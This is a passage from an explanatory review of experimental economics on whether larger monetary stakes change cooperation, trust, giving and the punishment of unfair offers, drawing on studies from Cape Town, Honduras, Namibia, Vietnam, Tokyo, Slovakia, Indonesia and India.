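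Players gave about one lempira more when their groupmates had given one lempira more on average in the previous round. Contributions split early into a high and a low path, and groups in which about 60 percent of members began above the norm were very likely to finish high. If higher stakes made people slightly more cautious in the first round, repeated play could turn that caution into a large difference. This effect would not appear in a game played only once, as in Cape Town.

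Papamichalis and colleagues also write that larger stakes can raise contributions when combined with feedback or comparisons between players, but the three studies they cite appear to be about other influences on cooperation. Liu and colleagues studied feedback as a signal in China, and Cárdenas and Mantilla studied competition between groups in Colombia. In *Water scarcity and support for costly institutions in public goods* (2023), farmers in Cambodia could vote for a costly arrangement that set a minimum contribution. Such studies may show that feedback or rules help people cooperate when the money matters to them. An experimenter would have to provide the same feedback at two rates of pay to show that larger stakes help.

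### Unequal endowments within a group

Two village experiments compared groups whose members received equal amounts of money with groups whose members received unequal amounts. Prediger (2011), in *How does income inequality affect cooperation and punishment in public good settings?*, recruited 120 villagers in southern Namibia for groups of four. In equal groups, each member received 30 tokens per round; in unequal groups, two received 20 and two received 40. Markussen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality, institutions and cooperation*, ran a one-shot version with more than 1,300 people in rural Vietnam. Members of equal groups received 60,000 dong each, while in unequal groups two received 30,000 and two received 90,000.

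In both countries, members with more money contributed a smaller share of it. Higher stakes could have reduced cooperation, but ideas about fairness could also explain the difference. Markussen and colleagues distinguish people who think it fair for everyone to give the same amount from people who think it fair for everyone to give the same share. If all four members of an unequal Vietnamese group give 20,000 dong because they believe in equal amounts, the poorer members give 67 percent of their money and the richer members 22 percent. If the experimenters instead tripled the stakes for a whole group of poorer members, all four could give 60,000 of their 90,000 dong, and the share would still be 67 percent. Unequal endowments raise the question of who should give how much, which does not arise when everyone's payoffs grow together.

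Unequal groups as a whole contributed more than equal ones in Namibia but less in Vietnam. The Vietnamese experiment also measured participants' expectations by paying them for accurate guesses about what others had given. People who expected more from others gave more themselves, and people in communes where residents reported more corruption expected less and gave less.

### What one decision cost

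Pay for a whole session can make an experiment look like a more severe test than it was. The table compares session pay with what a player lost in a single round by contributing everything rather than nothing. The figures for Namibia and Vietnam are based on the endowments in equal groups, and those for Cape Town are based on an assumed eight-hour day of casual work.

| Experiment | Pay for the session, in days' income | Cost of one full contribution, in days' income |
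|---|---|---|
| Cape Town, lower rate | 0.3–1.6 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Cape Town, higher rate | 1.7–8.5 | 0.4–1.9 |
| Honduras | 2–6 | 0.14 |
| Namibia | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Vietnam | 0.9 | 0.18 |

By this measure, the Cape Town experiment had by far the highest stakes. A Honduran who contributed everything in all ten rounds gave up 72 lempiras, or about a day and a half's income, but did so through ten small decisions and had a chance to influence what others did next. In Vietnam, the cost was lower than it appears because participants also played two other games and were paid for only one of the three, chosen at random.

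No public goods experiment appears to have had people play for weeks of income, though researchers have used stakes that large in simpler decisions. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (2021), participants promised to donate part of a lottery prize worth up to a month's average salary for people their age. They promised a smaller fraction of larger prizes, but still about 20 percent of the largest. But a donor doesn't need to worry about whether others will also give, so the result may not carry over to a public good.

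### Punishment when it costs more

Multiplying every payoff also makes punishment more expensive. In Cape Town, a punishment point cost the punisher 1.5 rand at the lower rate and 7.5 rand at the higher one, and took three times that amount from the target. Of the 60 pupils at each rate, 15 (25 percent) punished someone at the lower rate and 10 (17 percent) at the higher one.

Kocher and colleagues found no significant difference in punishment (p = 0.26), but their sample is even less informative about punishment than about contributions. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 23 percentage points, which would nearly eliminate punishment, to a rise of 6. A fall would not be surprising, since rejecting an unfair offer is also a way of paying to punish, and people do it less often at very high stakes, according to *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*.

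The pupils who punished assigned about as many points at the higher rate as at the lower one, 1.85 against 1.96 on average. Each point cost five times as much at the higher rate, and pupils as a whole spent about three times as many rand on punishment. At both rates, most punishers were high contributors who punished low contributors. Pupils who had given far less than the punisher received fewer points at the higher rate than at the lower one, but with so few punishers, this difference may be due to chance.

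Contributions were 7 percentage points higher in the game with punishment at the lower rate and 8 points higher at the higher rate. This suggests the threat of punishment worked equally well at both rates. However, the game with punishment always came second, so some of the increase may have come from participants having played before.

In Namibia, the threat of punishment did not raise contributions. Prediger had each group play six rounds without punishment and six with it, at the same price of one token to take away three. Participants punished often, and in 29 of 720 cases a player finished a round with a loss, which was possible only for someone who had paid to punish others. Players who had been punished did not give more afterwards, and some punished in return. Low contributors also punished high contributors. The Cape Town pupils could not retaliate because they played only one round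 with punishment.

The Namibian players with 20 tokens punished as often and as heavily as those with 40, although each punishment point cost them twice as large a share of their endowment. But the sums were small, since a token was worth 10 Namibian cents and an unskilled labourer earned about 40 Namibian dollars a day.

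## Temptation relative to the other payoffs, and absolute size, in the prisoner's dilemma

When Kocher and colleagues paid the Cape Town pupils five times as much per unit, every payoff in the game rose by the same factor. In a prisoner's dilemma, experimenters can also change one payoff without changing the others. This lets them test separately whether people cooperate less when defecting becomes more tempting and whether they cooperate less when all the sums become larger.

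### Three ratios

The best-known summary of the incentives in a prisoner's dilemma is the cooperation index, or K-index, which Anatol Rapoport proposed in 1967.

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

K is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value means a milder conflict between private gain and common benefit.

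Two other ratios separate the reasons a player has to defect.

Normalised gain = (T − R) / (R − P)

Normalised loss = (P − S) / (R − P)

Both take the gain from mutual cooperation as their unit, which is $2 in the running example. Defecting on a cooperator brings an extra $2, so the normalised gain is 1. Cooperating with a defector costs $1, so the normalised loss is 0.5.

| Game | T, R, P, S | K | Normalised gain | Normalised loss |
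|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every payoff × 1,000 | 5,000, 3,000, 1,000, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T lowered to 4 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| T raised to 50 | 50, 3, 1, 0 | 0.04 | 23.5 | 0.5 |
| *Golden Balls*, jackpot x | x, x/2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A larger jackpot on *Golden Balls* multiplies every payoff by the same factor, so it raises the absolute stakes but leaves the ratios between the payoffs unchanged.

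K equals 1 divided by (1 + normalised gain + normalised loss). Two games can therefore have the same K even though the main reason to defect is greed in one and fear of being cheated in the other. Gächter and colleagues point to several studies in which cooperation differed between games with the same K.

The three ratios also stay the same if an experimenter adds a fixed sum to every payoff, because they use only differences between payoffs. Relative temptation, (T − R)/T, changes. If a $5 show-up fee counted as part of each payoff, relative temptation in the running example would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

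### Evidence from comparing experiments

Experiments have used many different payoffs, so comparing them is one way to test the ratios. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analysed 2,340 cooperation rates from prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with 229,528 participants in all. They also calculated K for the public goods games, using the payoffs when everyone contributes and when no one does, and the best and worst payoffs a member can get. In the Cape Town game these are 40, 20, 50 and 10 units, so K is 0.5.

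Cooperation was higher where K was higher. The supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* gives a coefficient of 0.887 on the log odds of cooperation (95 percent confidence interval 0.708 to 1.065). Lowering T from 5 to 4 in the running example increases K by 0.1, which would raise a 50 percent cooperation rate to about 52 percent. The relationship is reliable but weak, with K explaining just under 2 percent of the variation in cooperation. Communication between players and the use of rewards or punishments each explained about 3.5 percent. K mattered much less in experiments where players could communicate.

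Jin and colleagues also compared experiments that paid participants according to their choices with experiments that did not, and found no significant difference in cooperation. For people who played with changing partners, the confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points less cooperation with payment to 1 point more, starting from a rate of 50 percent. But this compares some payment with none and does not test whether $500 has a different effect from $5.

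Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and separated two incentives to defect. Mengel defines risk, (P − S)/P, as the percentage loss from cooperating with a defector, and temptation, the (T − R)/T used earlier, as the percentage gain from defecting on a cooperator. In the running example, risk is 100 percent because a player who cooperates with a defector loses the whole dollar she would have got by defecting.

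Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained the differences between games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel concluded that policymakers who want more cooperation would probably do better to reduce the risk of cooperating than to reduce the temptation to defect.

Gächter and colleagues reanalysed Mengel's 73 games without a fixed partner and came to doubt the result for risk. Some of these games had P equal to S, and in others the two players earned at least as much in total when only one cooperated as when both did. In the 36 games that met both conditions for a standard prisoner's dilemma, the estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. The estimated effect of temptation was large in those games (about 5 percentage points less cooperation for each 0.1 increase in temptation),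 but so imprecise that it could have been due to chance. The experiments also differed in their instructions and procedures, which may also have affected cooperation.

### Changing one payoff at a time

To avoid these problems, Gächter and colleagues designed eight games that differed only in their payoffs. R was always 500 points, T was 600 or 800, and P was 200 or 400. They chose S so that risk was 55 or 90 percent. The games also varied in what the researchers call efficiency, (R − P)/R, the share of the reward for mutual cooperation that players lose if both defect. Efficiency was 60 percent when P was 200 and 20 percent when P was 400. Because the games covered every combination, the researchers could change temptation, risk or efficiency while holding the other two constant.

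In the first study, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, signed up to play all eight games (a within-person design). They did not learn any results until the end, when the computer picked one game for payment. In the second study, 1,609 Mechanical Turk workers each played only one of the eight games (a between-person design).

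The table shows how the average cooperation rate changed, in percentage points, when one feature changed and the other two stayed the same.

| Change | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| T rises from 600 to 800 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| Efficiency rises from 20 to 60 percent | +10 | +5 | +8 |
| Risk rises from 55 to 90 percent | −2 | −3 | −1 |

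Raising T from 600 to 800 tripled the gain from defecting on a cooperator, from 100 to 300 points. People who saw both values cooperated less often at the higher one, but people who saw only one value cooperated about equally often whichever it was. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in the second group runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The effect may depend on the game's efficiency, since cooperation fell by 6 or 7 percentage points in the high-efficiency games and rose by 6 in the low-efficiency games, but neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance.

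Gächter and colleagues suggest that temptation mattered only in the first study because seeing T change from game to game drew attention to it. Someone who sees a single game with T at 800 and R at 500 has no other game to show her that 800 is a lot. Expectations also played a part. Participants who saw both values expected less cooperation from others when T was high, and by the researchers' estimate this accounted for 15 to 21 percent of the fall. (The estimate assumes that nothing else affected both what people expected and what they did.)

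Efficiency was the only feature that affected cooperation in every group, and a preliminary experiment with 62 people and 15 other games had a similar result. Players evidently responded more consistently to what they could gain together than to what one could gain at the other's expense.

K, which combines all these incentives, also predicted cooperation. Across both studies, cooperation was about 3 percentage points higher for each 0.1 increase in K, close to Jin and colleagues' estimate. But participants earned only about $3 to $5, or just under £5 in Nottingham, so the experiments don't show whether the ratios matter more or less when the sums are large.

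### Multiplying every payoff

In a suburb of Tokyo, 479 residents aged 20 to 59 each played a prisoner's dilemma at three stakes: 300, 800 and 1,500 yen, or about $2.50, $6.70 and $12.50. Each player received the sum and chose whether to keep it or give it to the other player, who would then receive double. If the sum is e, then T is 3e, R is 2e, P is e and S is zero. K is therefore one third at any stake, and the normalised gain and loss are both 1.

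When both players chose at the same time, 85 percent cooperated at 300 yen. Of those who kept the money at 1,500 yen, 75 percent gave it away at 300 yen. If nearly everyone who cooperated at 1,500 yen also did so at 300 yen, then between 40 and 50 percent cooperated at 1,500 yen, and multiplying every payoff by five reduced cooperation by roughly 35 to 45 percentage points.

Higher stakes strongly reduced cooperation even when the residents did not have to guess whether the other player would cooperate. The researchers tested this in case the residents had cooperated less at higher stakes because they expected others to do the same. In this version of the game, one player moved second and could respond to the other's choice, and each resident stated what she would do if the first player had cooperated. At 300 yen, 82 percent cooperated in return, including 60 percent of those who would have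 kept the money at 1,500 yen.

The residents always played the games in ascending order of stakes, which could have exaggerated the effect. Gächter and colleagues found that people tend to cooperate less in later games even when they get no feedback. But the Japanese researchers found a strong effect again when 162 students played 30 games for 100, 200 or 400 yen in random order.

The students' results also suggest that the absolute size of the sums mattered little. Averaged over all three stakes, the students cooperated 45 percent of the time. The 48 residents under 25 cooperated 47 percent of the time when both players chose at once, although their sums were nearly four times as large on average. Whether a stake counted as high evidently depended on the other games a person played. The students' highest stake, 400 yen, was only half the residents' middle one.

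A further experiment suggested that the low stakes had encouraged cooperation more than the high stakes had discouraged it. When 434 of the same residents played a single game with 1,000 yen, they gave away 32 percent on average, fairly close to the cooperation rate at 1,500 yen and far below the rate at 300 yen. The researchers argue that many people want to see themselves as decent and will cooperate for that reason when it costs little. A person who sees only one stake can't tell whether cooperating is cheap or expensive. The comparison isn't exact, because residents could give part of the 1,000 yen but had to give all or nothing in the other games.

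The researchers also acknowledged that seeing several stakes may have made participants aware that their behaviour was being judged. Someone who sees the same game three times with only the money changed may well infer that the experimenter expects her to respond to the change. The effect may not occur outside the laboratory if people don't care about appearing decent there.

Older experiments that varied the stakes found less of an effect. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Messé and colleagues (1971) found that the level of reward had no significant effect on cooperation, although people who took part for money cooperated more than those who took part for research credit. In another experiment, one player moved after the other, and each person saw only one of two stakes. First movers cooperated about equally often at both stakes, but second movers were less likely to return cooperation when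 the stakes were higher. Behaviour can therefore change with the stakes even when each person sees only one.

### Dollars and cents

Furlong and Opfer (2009), in *Cognitive Constraints on How Economic Rewards Affect Cooperation*, tested whether players respond to the number in a payoff table or to its monetary value. In one version, mutual cooperation paid $3 and defecting on a cooperator paid $5, as in the running example. In another, the same amounts were written as 300 and 500 cents. Cooperation rose from less than 10 percent in dollars to around 30 percent in cents.

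Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 cents to 300 cents also increased cooperation, but raising it to $3 did not. Furlong and Opfer argued that people perceive numbers logarithmically and compare the ratio of the logarithms. The logarithm of 3 is 68 percent of the logarithm of 5, while the logarithm of 300 is 92 percent of the logarithm of 500. By this account, the reward for cooperating seems closer to the reward for defecting when the amounts are written as 300 and 500 cents than as $3 and $5.

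The explanation depends on taking the ratio of the logarithms. The logarithms of 3 and 5 differ by the same amount as those of 300 and 500, so a player who compared differences would behave the same way in both versions. In *How economic rewards affect cooperation reconsidered*, Kagel and Schley (2013) raised another objection, that the same calculation brings R closer to P, which should make mutual cooperation look less worthwhile in cents.

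Kagel and Schley also failed to replicate the result. In their first study, 114 people played repeated games for real money, with a 75 percent chance after each round that the game would continue. One group saw payoffs such as 3 and 5 points and the other saw 300 and 500, but each point in the second group was worth a hundredth as much. In the first rounds, the group with small numbers cooperated 65 percent of the time and the group with large numbers 58 percent. The difference was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the original result.

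Their second study used the original software, in which participants played 80 rounds against a computer that began by cooperating and then copied each player's previous move. Cooperation was 8 or 9 points higher with large numbers, among both paid and unpaid participants, but neither difference was significant. With only about 25 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Paid participants cooperated more than unpaid ones, but they came from the economics department's pool of volunteers and the unpaid ones from the psychology department's, so payment may not be the reason.

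In a press release, Ohio State's *Sometimes 100 cents feels like it's worth more than a dollar*, Opfer suggested that political parties or large corporations might cooperate over sums such as the $700 billion American bank bailout because the numbers awed them. The evidence does not support this, because Furlong and Opfer had told participants to earn as much pretend money as possible, so even the change from 3 cents to $3 was hypothetical. Holt and Laury's lotteries, described earlier, show that people may respond little to stakes they only imagine.

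### Which effect is larger

The table compares the effect of a larger temptation with the effect of larger sums, in percentage points. It includes the Cape Town public goods game because its participants saw only one rate of pay. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Change | People who saw both versions | People who saw one version |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from defecting on a cooperator tripled by raising T alone | −9 to −11 | 0 (−5 to +4) |
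| Every payoff multiplied by five | About −35 to −45 | −1.5 (−12 to +9) |

People who saw both versions responded more to larger sums than to a larger temptation. The comparison is rough, because a fivefold change is bigger than a threefold one and the experiments used different games in different countries, but it contradicts the idea that only the ratios matter. People who saw only one version showed no clear response to either change, so the evidence also does not support the idea that only absolute size matters.

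It is hard to tell which column applies outside the laboratory. Someone who routinely keeps small agreements and then has a chance to break a very large one can compare the two, as the residents near Tokyo could. A person who faces one large decision without having faced a smaller one is more like the participants who saw only one game. The people who compared stakes did so within a single session, so the experiments don't show whether a small agreement from years ago would have the same effect. The largest sums in the Tokyo experiments were about $12.50, so the results are weak evidence about decisions worth months of income.

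### How a change in T passes for a change in stakes

Suppose two fishing crews have agreed to limit their catches. If the price of fish doubles, every outcome is worth twice as much and K stays the same. This holds even if each crew pays a fixed amount for fuel, because subtracting the same cost from every payoff leaves their differences unchanged. But if a buyer offers a large bonus to whichever crew lands much more fish than the other, only T rises. People would probably say the stakes had gone up in both cases.

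The same confusion can arise when researchers measure stakes by the largest prize. In the running example, an experimenter can raise the largest prize from $5 to $50 either by multiplying every payoff by ten or by raising T alone.

| | Every payoff × 10 | Only T × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest prize | $50 | $50 |
| Reward for mutual cooperation | $30 | $3 |
| Gain from defecting on a cooperator | $20 | $47 |
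| K | 0.4 | 0.04 |

If cooperation falls when an experimenter raises only T from $5 to $50, the cause could be the larger prize or the fact that cooperating now pays so little compared with defecting. To tell which, the experimenter would also have to run a game in which every payoff is ten times as large. If people cooperated as often in that game as in the original $5 game, the larger prize could not be the reason they cooperated less when only T rose.

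Raising R alone can instead make it look as if higher stakes increase cooperation. Gächter and colleagues describe an experiment by Gary Charness and others in which cooperation increased as R increased. A higher R meant there was more money to be won, but it also made mutual cooperation more valuable and defection less tempting. The experiment can't show whether the larger sums or the weaker temptation to defect changed people's behaviour.

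## Trust, giving and the rejection of unfair offers at high stakes

A person may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because she is generous, because she trusts the other player to cooperate too, or because she has learned that people who feel cheated retaliate. Economists have designed other games that isolate these motives, and a few have run them with stakes of several months' income or more, well above those in the public goods experiments.

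### Giving money away

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. Because the other player cannot reward or punish the giver, the gift is a fairly direct measure of generosity.

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, pooled 18 comparisons between dictator games with smaller and larger sums of real money. On average, people gave a smaller share when the sum was larger. The difference was 0.145 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27), which is about 3 percentage points if the standard deviation is 20 percentage points. For comparison, an earlier review that they cite found that people give away about 28 percent on average.

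Most of these experiments did not raise the stakes very far. The median high-stakes sum was only $20, and the median increase was 4.5-fold. Experiments with a larger increase tended to find a larger effect, which Larney and colleagues summarized as

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(m)

where m is the number of times larger the high stakes were. A hundredfold increase gives a d of 0.44, or a fall of about 9 points with the same standard deviation. By this formula, the stakes would have to rise about 3,000-fold for d to reach 0.8, which researchers conventionally call a large effect.

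The formula is less reliable than it looks, because the relationship between m and d is significant only in a one-tailed test, and the only hundredfold increases come from two versions of one experiment in Bangladesh, where the higher sum was worth about 100 days' wages. In one version, people gave from their own money, and they gave a much smaller share at high stakes (d = 1.10). In the other, people took money from the other player, and there was no sign that higher stakes made them greedier (d = −0.10). Only 45 people played each version, but the confidence intervals don't overlap, so the effect of high stakes may depend on whose money people think it is.

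### Offers that the other person can refuse

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything.

Proposers in ultimatum games in industrialized societies offer 40 to 50 percent on average, and responders often reject offers below 20 or 30 percent. A proposer who offers half may therefore be generous or just afraid of rejection. Across 13 comparisons, Larney and colleagues found that higher stakes had almost no effect on offers (d = 0.02, confidence interval −0.10 to 0.14), although the median high-stakes sum was $100. They suggest that a larger sum makes proposers want to keep more but also makes them more afraid of losing it. This fits the theory of rising risk aversion, but the difference in the effect of stakes between the ultimatum and dictator games could be due to chance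 (p = 0.16).

Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, had reached a similar explanation from an experiment with students in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Each student played twice, with a different partner each time. In the first round, everyone played for 5,000 rupiah (about $2.30). In the second, one group played for 5,000 rupiah again, another for 40,000 and a third for 200,000 (about $93, or three times what the average participant spent in a month). Students did not know that the stakes would rise until the second round began.

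| Sum in the second round | Average offer, first round | Average offer, second round |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 rupiah | 46.7% | 39.9% |
| 40,000 rupiah | 43.3% | 44.8% |
| 200,000 rupiah | 38.5% | 41.9% |

Offers fell by 7 points when the stakes stayed the same and rose by 3 points when the stakes increased to 200,000 rupiah. The difference between these two changes is just short of significant at the 5 percent level. In the 200,000-rupiah group, 9 of the 37 student proposers offered less than a fifth of the money in the first round, but only 3 did so after the stakes rose.

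Proposers may learn to offer less at high stakes as they gain experience. In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) had people in Slovakia play ten rounds against changing, anonymous opponents. Each person played every round for the same stake of 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, worth about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages. First-round offers averaged 45, 46 and 42 percent, with no significant differences. Among proposers who began by offering at least 35 percent, offers fell over the ten rounds at the two higher stakes but not at the lowest. The few who began lower at the highest stakes raised their offers, so the overall average there fell only a little.

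To explain the decline, Slonim and Roth used a simple learning model in which players repeat whatever has paid well before. In the model, proposers at higher stakes learn to offer less because responders reject low offers less often.

### Refusing an unfair offer

Rejecting an unfair offer is another way of paying to punish. The table shows how often responders rejected offers in three countries. The figures for Indonesia come from the second round of Cameron's experiment, and those for India come from the two largest sums in an experiment described below.

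| Country | Sum to divide | Approximate worth | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 60 crowns | 2.5 hours' wages | 17% |
| Slovakia | 300 crowns | 12.5 hours' wages | 12% |
| Slovakia | 1,500 crowns | 62.5 hours' wages | 9% |
| Indonesia | 5,000 rupiah | 2 days' spending | 31% |
| Indonesia | 40,000 rupiah | 18 days' spending | 9% |
| Indonesia | 200,000 rupiah | 3 months' spending | 10% |
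| India | 2,000 rupees | A month's income | More than 25% |
| India | 20,000 rupees | A year's income | 4% |

Rejection rates depend on how fair the offers were and how willing responders were to reject them, so some of the fall in rejections in Indonesia may have come from fairer offers. Cameron estimated that a responder was 17 percentage points more likely to accept a given share of 200,000 rupiah than the same share of 5,000, but this result is significant at the 5 percent level only in a one-tailed test. In an earlier version of the paper, Cameron (1995) reported that responders seemed just as willing to reject a given share at high stakes. One student turned down 41,000 rupiah, about as much as he spent in a month.

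The Slovak experiment gives clearer evidence because each responder made ten decisions. Responders rejected 26 percent of offers below half at the lowest stakes, compared with 14 percent at the highest. The gap was widest for moderately unfair offers. By Slonim and Roth's estimates, responders would reject an offer of 25 percent about 78 percent of the time at the lowest stakes and 33 percent at the highest. For an offer of 45 percent, the rates are 9 and 1.5 percent.

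These estimates also suggest that proposers at high stakes had reason to offer only slightly less. The table gives the average share of the sum that a proposer would keep, counting rejections as zero.

| Offer | Lowest stakes | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 50% |
| 45% | 50% | 54% |

An offer of 25 percent is a very poor choice at the lowest stakes but only a slightly poor one at the highest. If the estimates hold for offers in between, the most profitable offer falls from about 45 percent at the lowest stakes to about 35 percent at the highest.

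Slonim and Roth also explained why earlier experiments had missed the effect. They generated 500 artificial data sets in which responders rejected offers less often at higher stakes, then analysed each one. They detected the effect in fewer than one in twenty data sets when they used one round of data, and in almost all of them when they used all ten rounds. A single round contains few informative decisions because more than three-quarters of the offers in the real experiment were at least 40 percent of the sum being divided, and responders rarely reject such offers at any stakes.

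Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, avoided this problem by nudging proposers towards low offers. They ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums of 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees. A day's wage was about 100 rupees, so the largest sum was worth around 200 days' work. An offer of one-fifth would have been worth about 40 days' work at the highest stakes and 20 minutes' work at the lowest.

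Andersen and colleagues report that responders were less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage when the stakes were high. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the experiment, responders rejected more than a quarter of offers when about a month's income was at stake, but only one of 24 when about a year's income was. Proposers offered smaller percentages as the stakes rose, so better offers can't explain the drop in rejections.

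With only 24 decisions at the highest stakes, the true rejection rate could have been as high as 21 percent. But the fall in rejections is large and agrees with the results from Slovakia. It also counts against Fehr and Schmidt's linear formula, in which a person who would reject 20 percent of a day's wage would also reject 20 percent of a year's. The persistence of punishment as the stakes rose seems remarkable, because people who would reject an unfair share of a day's pay might have been expected to accept one well before a month's income was at stake.

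Imagined stakes are as misleading here as in Holt and Laury's lotteries. Cameron had another 40 pairs play without real money, and responders rejected 53 percent of offers when the sum was 5,000 rupiah and 45 percent when it was 200,000. The drop was not significant once Cameron controlled for the offers.

### Trust and repayment

In the trust game, a sender decides how much of a sum to pass to a receiver, and the experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three. The receiver then decides how much to send back.

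In *Does stake size matter in trust games* (2005), Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson ran this game in rural Bangladesh. The share of the money that senders passed on fell significantly as the stakes rose. But even when the sums were very large, most senders passed on a substantial share, and most receivers sent a substantial share back.

The fall in the amount senders passed on at high stakes may reflect less trust in receivers, but it could also reflect a greater dislike of risk. Suppose a sender has $100 and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The receiver will return either half or nothing, so if she sends it all, she ends up with $150 or nothing. If she cares only about her average earnings, she will send it all when she thinks the receiver is more than two-thirds likely to return half. A more cautious sender, whose utility is the square root of the amount she ends up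 with, needs to be more than 82 percent sure to prefer sending everything to sending nothing. If larger sums make people more cautious, as they did in Holt and Laury's lotteries, a sender could pass on less without trusting the receiver any less.

The receiver in a trust game does not face the sender's risk, since she already knows what the sender has done. Fehr, Fischbacher and Tougareva (2002), in *Do High Stakes and Competition Undermine Fairness?*, studied this kind of decision in an experimental labour market in Russia. Employers offered wages, and workers then chose how much effort to make. Effort cost workers money, so a selfish worker would make as little as possible whatever the wage. At high stakes, participants earned two to three months' income, ten times as much as in the ordinary version. Workers still repaid generous wages with more effort, and the higher stakes did not noticeably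 weaken this response.

The evidence on repayment is mixed, since second movers in two of the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier returned cooperation less often at higher stakes. The Russian result is still important because the sums were much larger. It suggests that people may keep repaying kindness at stakes that would make others reluctant to offer it first.

### Mutual trust over several moves

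In the centipede game, players take turns choosing whether to pass or end the game. Each pass increases the total amount of money, but whoever ends the game takes the larger share. Players therefore benefit from passing for a while, but each would like to be the one who stops.

Suppose Ann can stop at once and take $4, leaving Ben $1. If she passes, Ben can take $8 and leave her $2. If he also passes, she can take $16 and leave him $4. Selfish players who know when the game must end should stop at the first move. The player with the last move will do better by stopping, so the player before should stop first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move.

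Parco, Rapoport and Stein (2002), in *Effects of Financial Incentives on the Breakdown of Mutual Trust*, found that high pay brought play in a three-person version closer to this selfish outcome. By contrast, stakes have modest effects on giving and on ultimatum offers, and the structure of the game helps explain the difference.

Ann needs only a little trust to pass on her first move. Passing earns her $12 more than stopping if Ben then passes and $2 less if he stops, so she expects to earn more by passing if she thinks there is more than a one-in-seven chance that he will pass. But if she is cautious enough to value money logarithmically, she will pass only if she thinks that chance is more than one in three. Ben may also be more cautious at high stakes, and if Ann expects this, she has another reason to stop. Someone who gives money away in the dictator game doesn't have to worry about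 what the other player will do or expects her to do.

A single player can also end the game for everyone. In a nine-move game, 39 percent of games will reach the end if players pass 90 percent of the time, but only 13 percent will if they pass 80 percent of the time. That 10-point drop in passing cuts the number of completed games by two-thirds, while a 10-point drop in contributions to a public goods game would be a modest result because researchers average them.

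Experience probably mattered too, because the players repeated the game many times and those who had lost money by passing could learn to stop earlier. Slovak proposers' first offers were similar at all three stakes and diverged only as the proposers gained experience. A one-shot experiment would not have shown either change.

### High stakes on a small budget

Cameron's 1994 experiment in Indonesia shows roughly how much researchers can save by working in a low-income country. Indonesia's output per person was then $670 a year, less than 3 percent of the American figure. If all 37 pairs who played for 200,000 rupiah had agreed on a split, that round would have cost about $3,400. An equivalent stake of three months' spending for 37 pairs of American students who spent $1,500 a month would have cost about $167,000.

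Slonim and Roth add a statistical reason for running experiments in such countries. Other things being equal, a wider range of stakes within an experiment makes a difference in behaviour easier to detect. A researcher whose budget would cover a comparison of $5 with $50 in a rich country might be able to compare an hour's wages with several weeks' wages elsewhere.

The stakes cost the researcher little but matter a great deal to the participants, which raises an ethical problem. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* raises the question of whether it is right to offer poor villagers a month's or a year's income when some will probably lose it, especially after the experimenters have nudged proposers towards offers that responders are more likely to reject. In India, more than a quarter of the pairs who could have shared a month's income got nothing. Proposers whose offers were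 rejected lost the money even if they had followed the nudge.

### Whether culture changes along with the stakes

Van den Assem and colleagues' objection about culture is most serious when researchers compare groups from different countries, such as Indonesians playing for three months' spending and Americans playing for $10. The studies by Cameron, by Slonim and Roth, and by Andersen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people in the same country at different stakes. Culture can't explain why Indian villagers rejected fewer offers at 20,000 rupees than at 2,000, but people elsewhere might respond to the same increase differently.

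Attitudes to unfair offers vary between societies. Henrich and Henrich, in *Fairness Without Punishment*, report that most villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji accepted offers of zero and were much less willing to punish than American students. Kenyan farmers were far more willing than American students to reject low offers, and almost half rejected an offer of 30 percent, according to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*. Henrich (2000) argued from experiments with the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon that researchers can't assume all humans make economic decisions the same way.

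These differences could hide or exaggerate the effect of stakes. On Yasawa, there were so few rejections to begin with that higher stakes could hardly reduce them, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that stakes don't matter. Rejections had much more room to fall in the Kenyan villages. Cameron's students, at least, were not unusual, since their offers and responses at 5,000 rupiah did not differ significantly from those of Americans playing for $10, which had similar purchasing power.

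Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, studied why cooperation differs between countries. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) They ran one-shot public goods games in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey. Participants made an ordinary contribution, filled in a table of contributions like the one the Zurich students completed, and said what they expected others to give.

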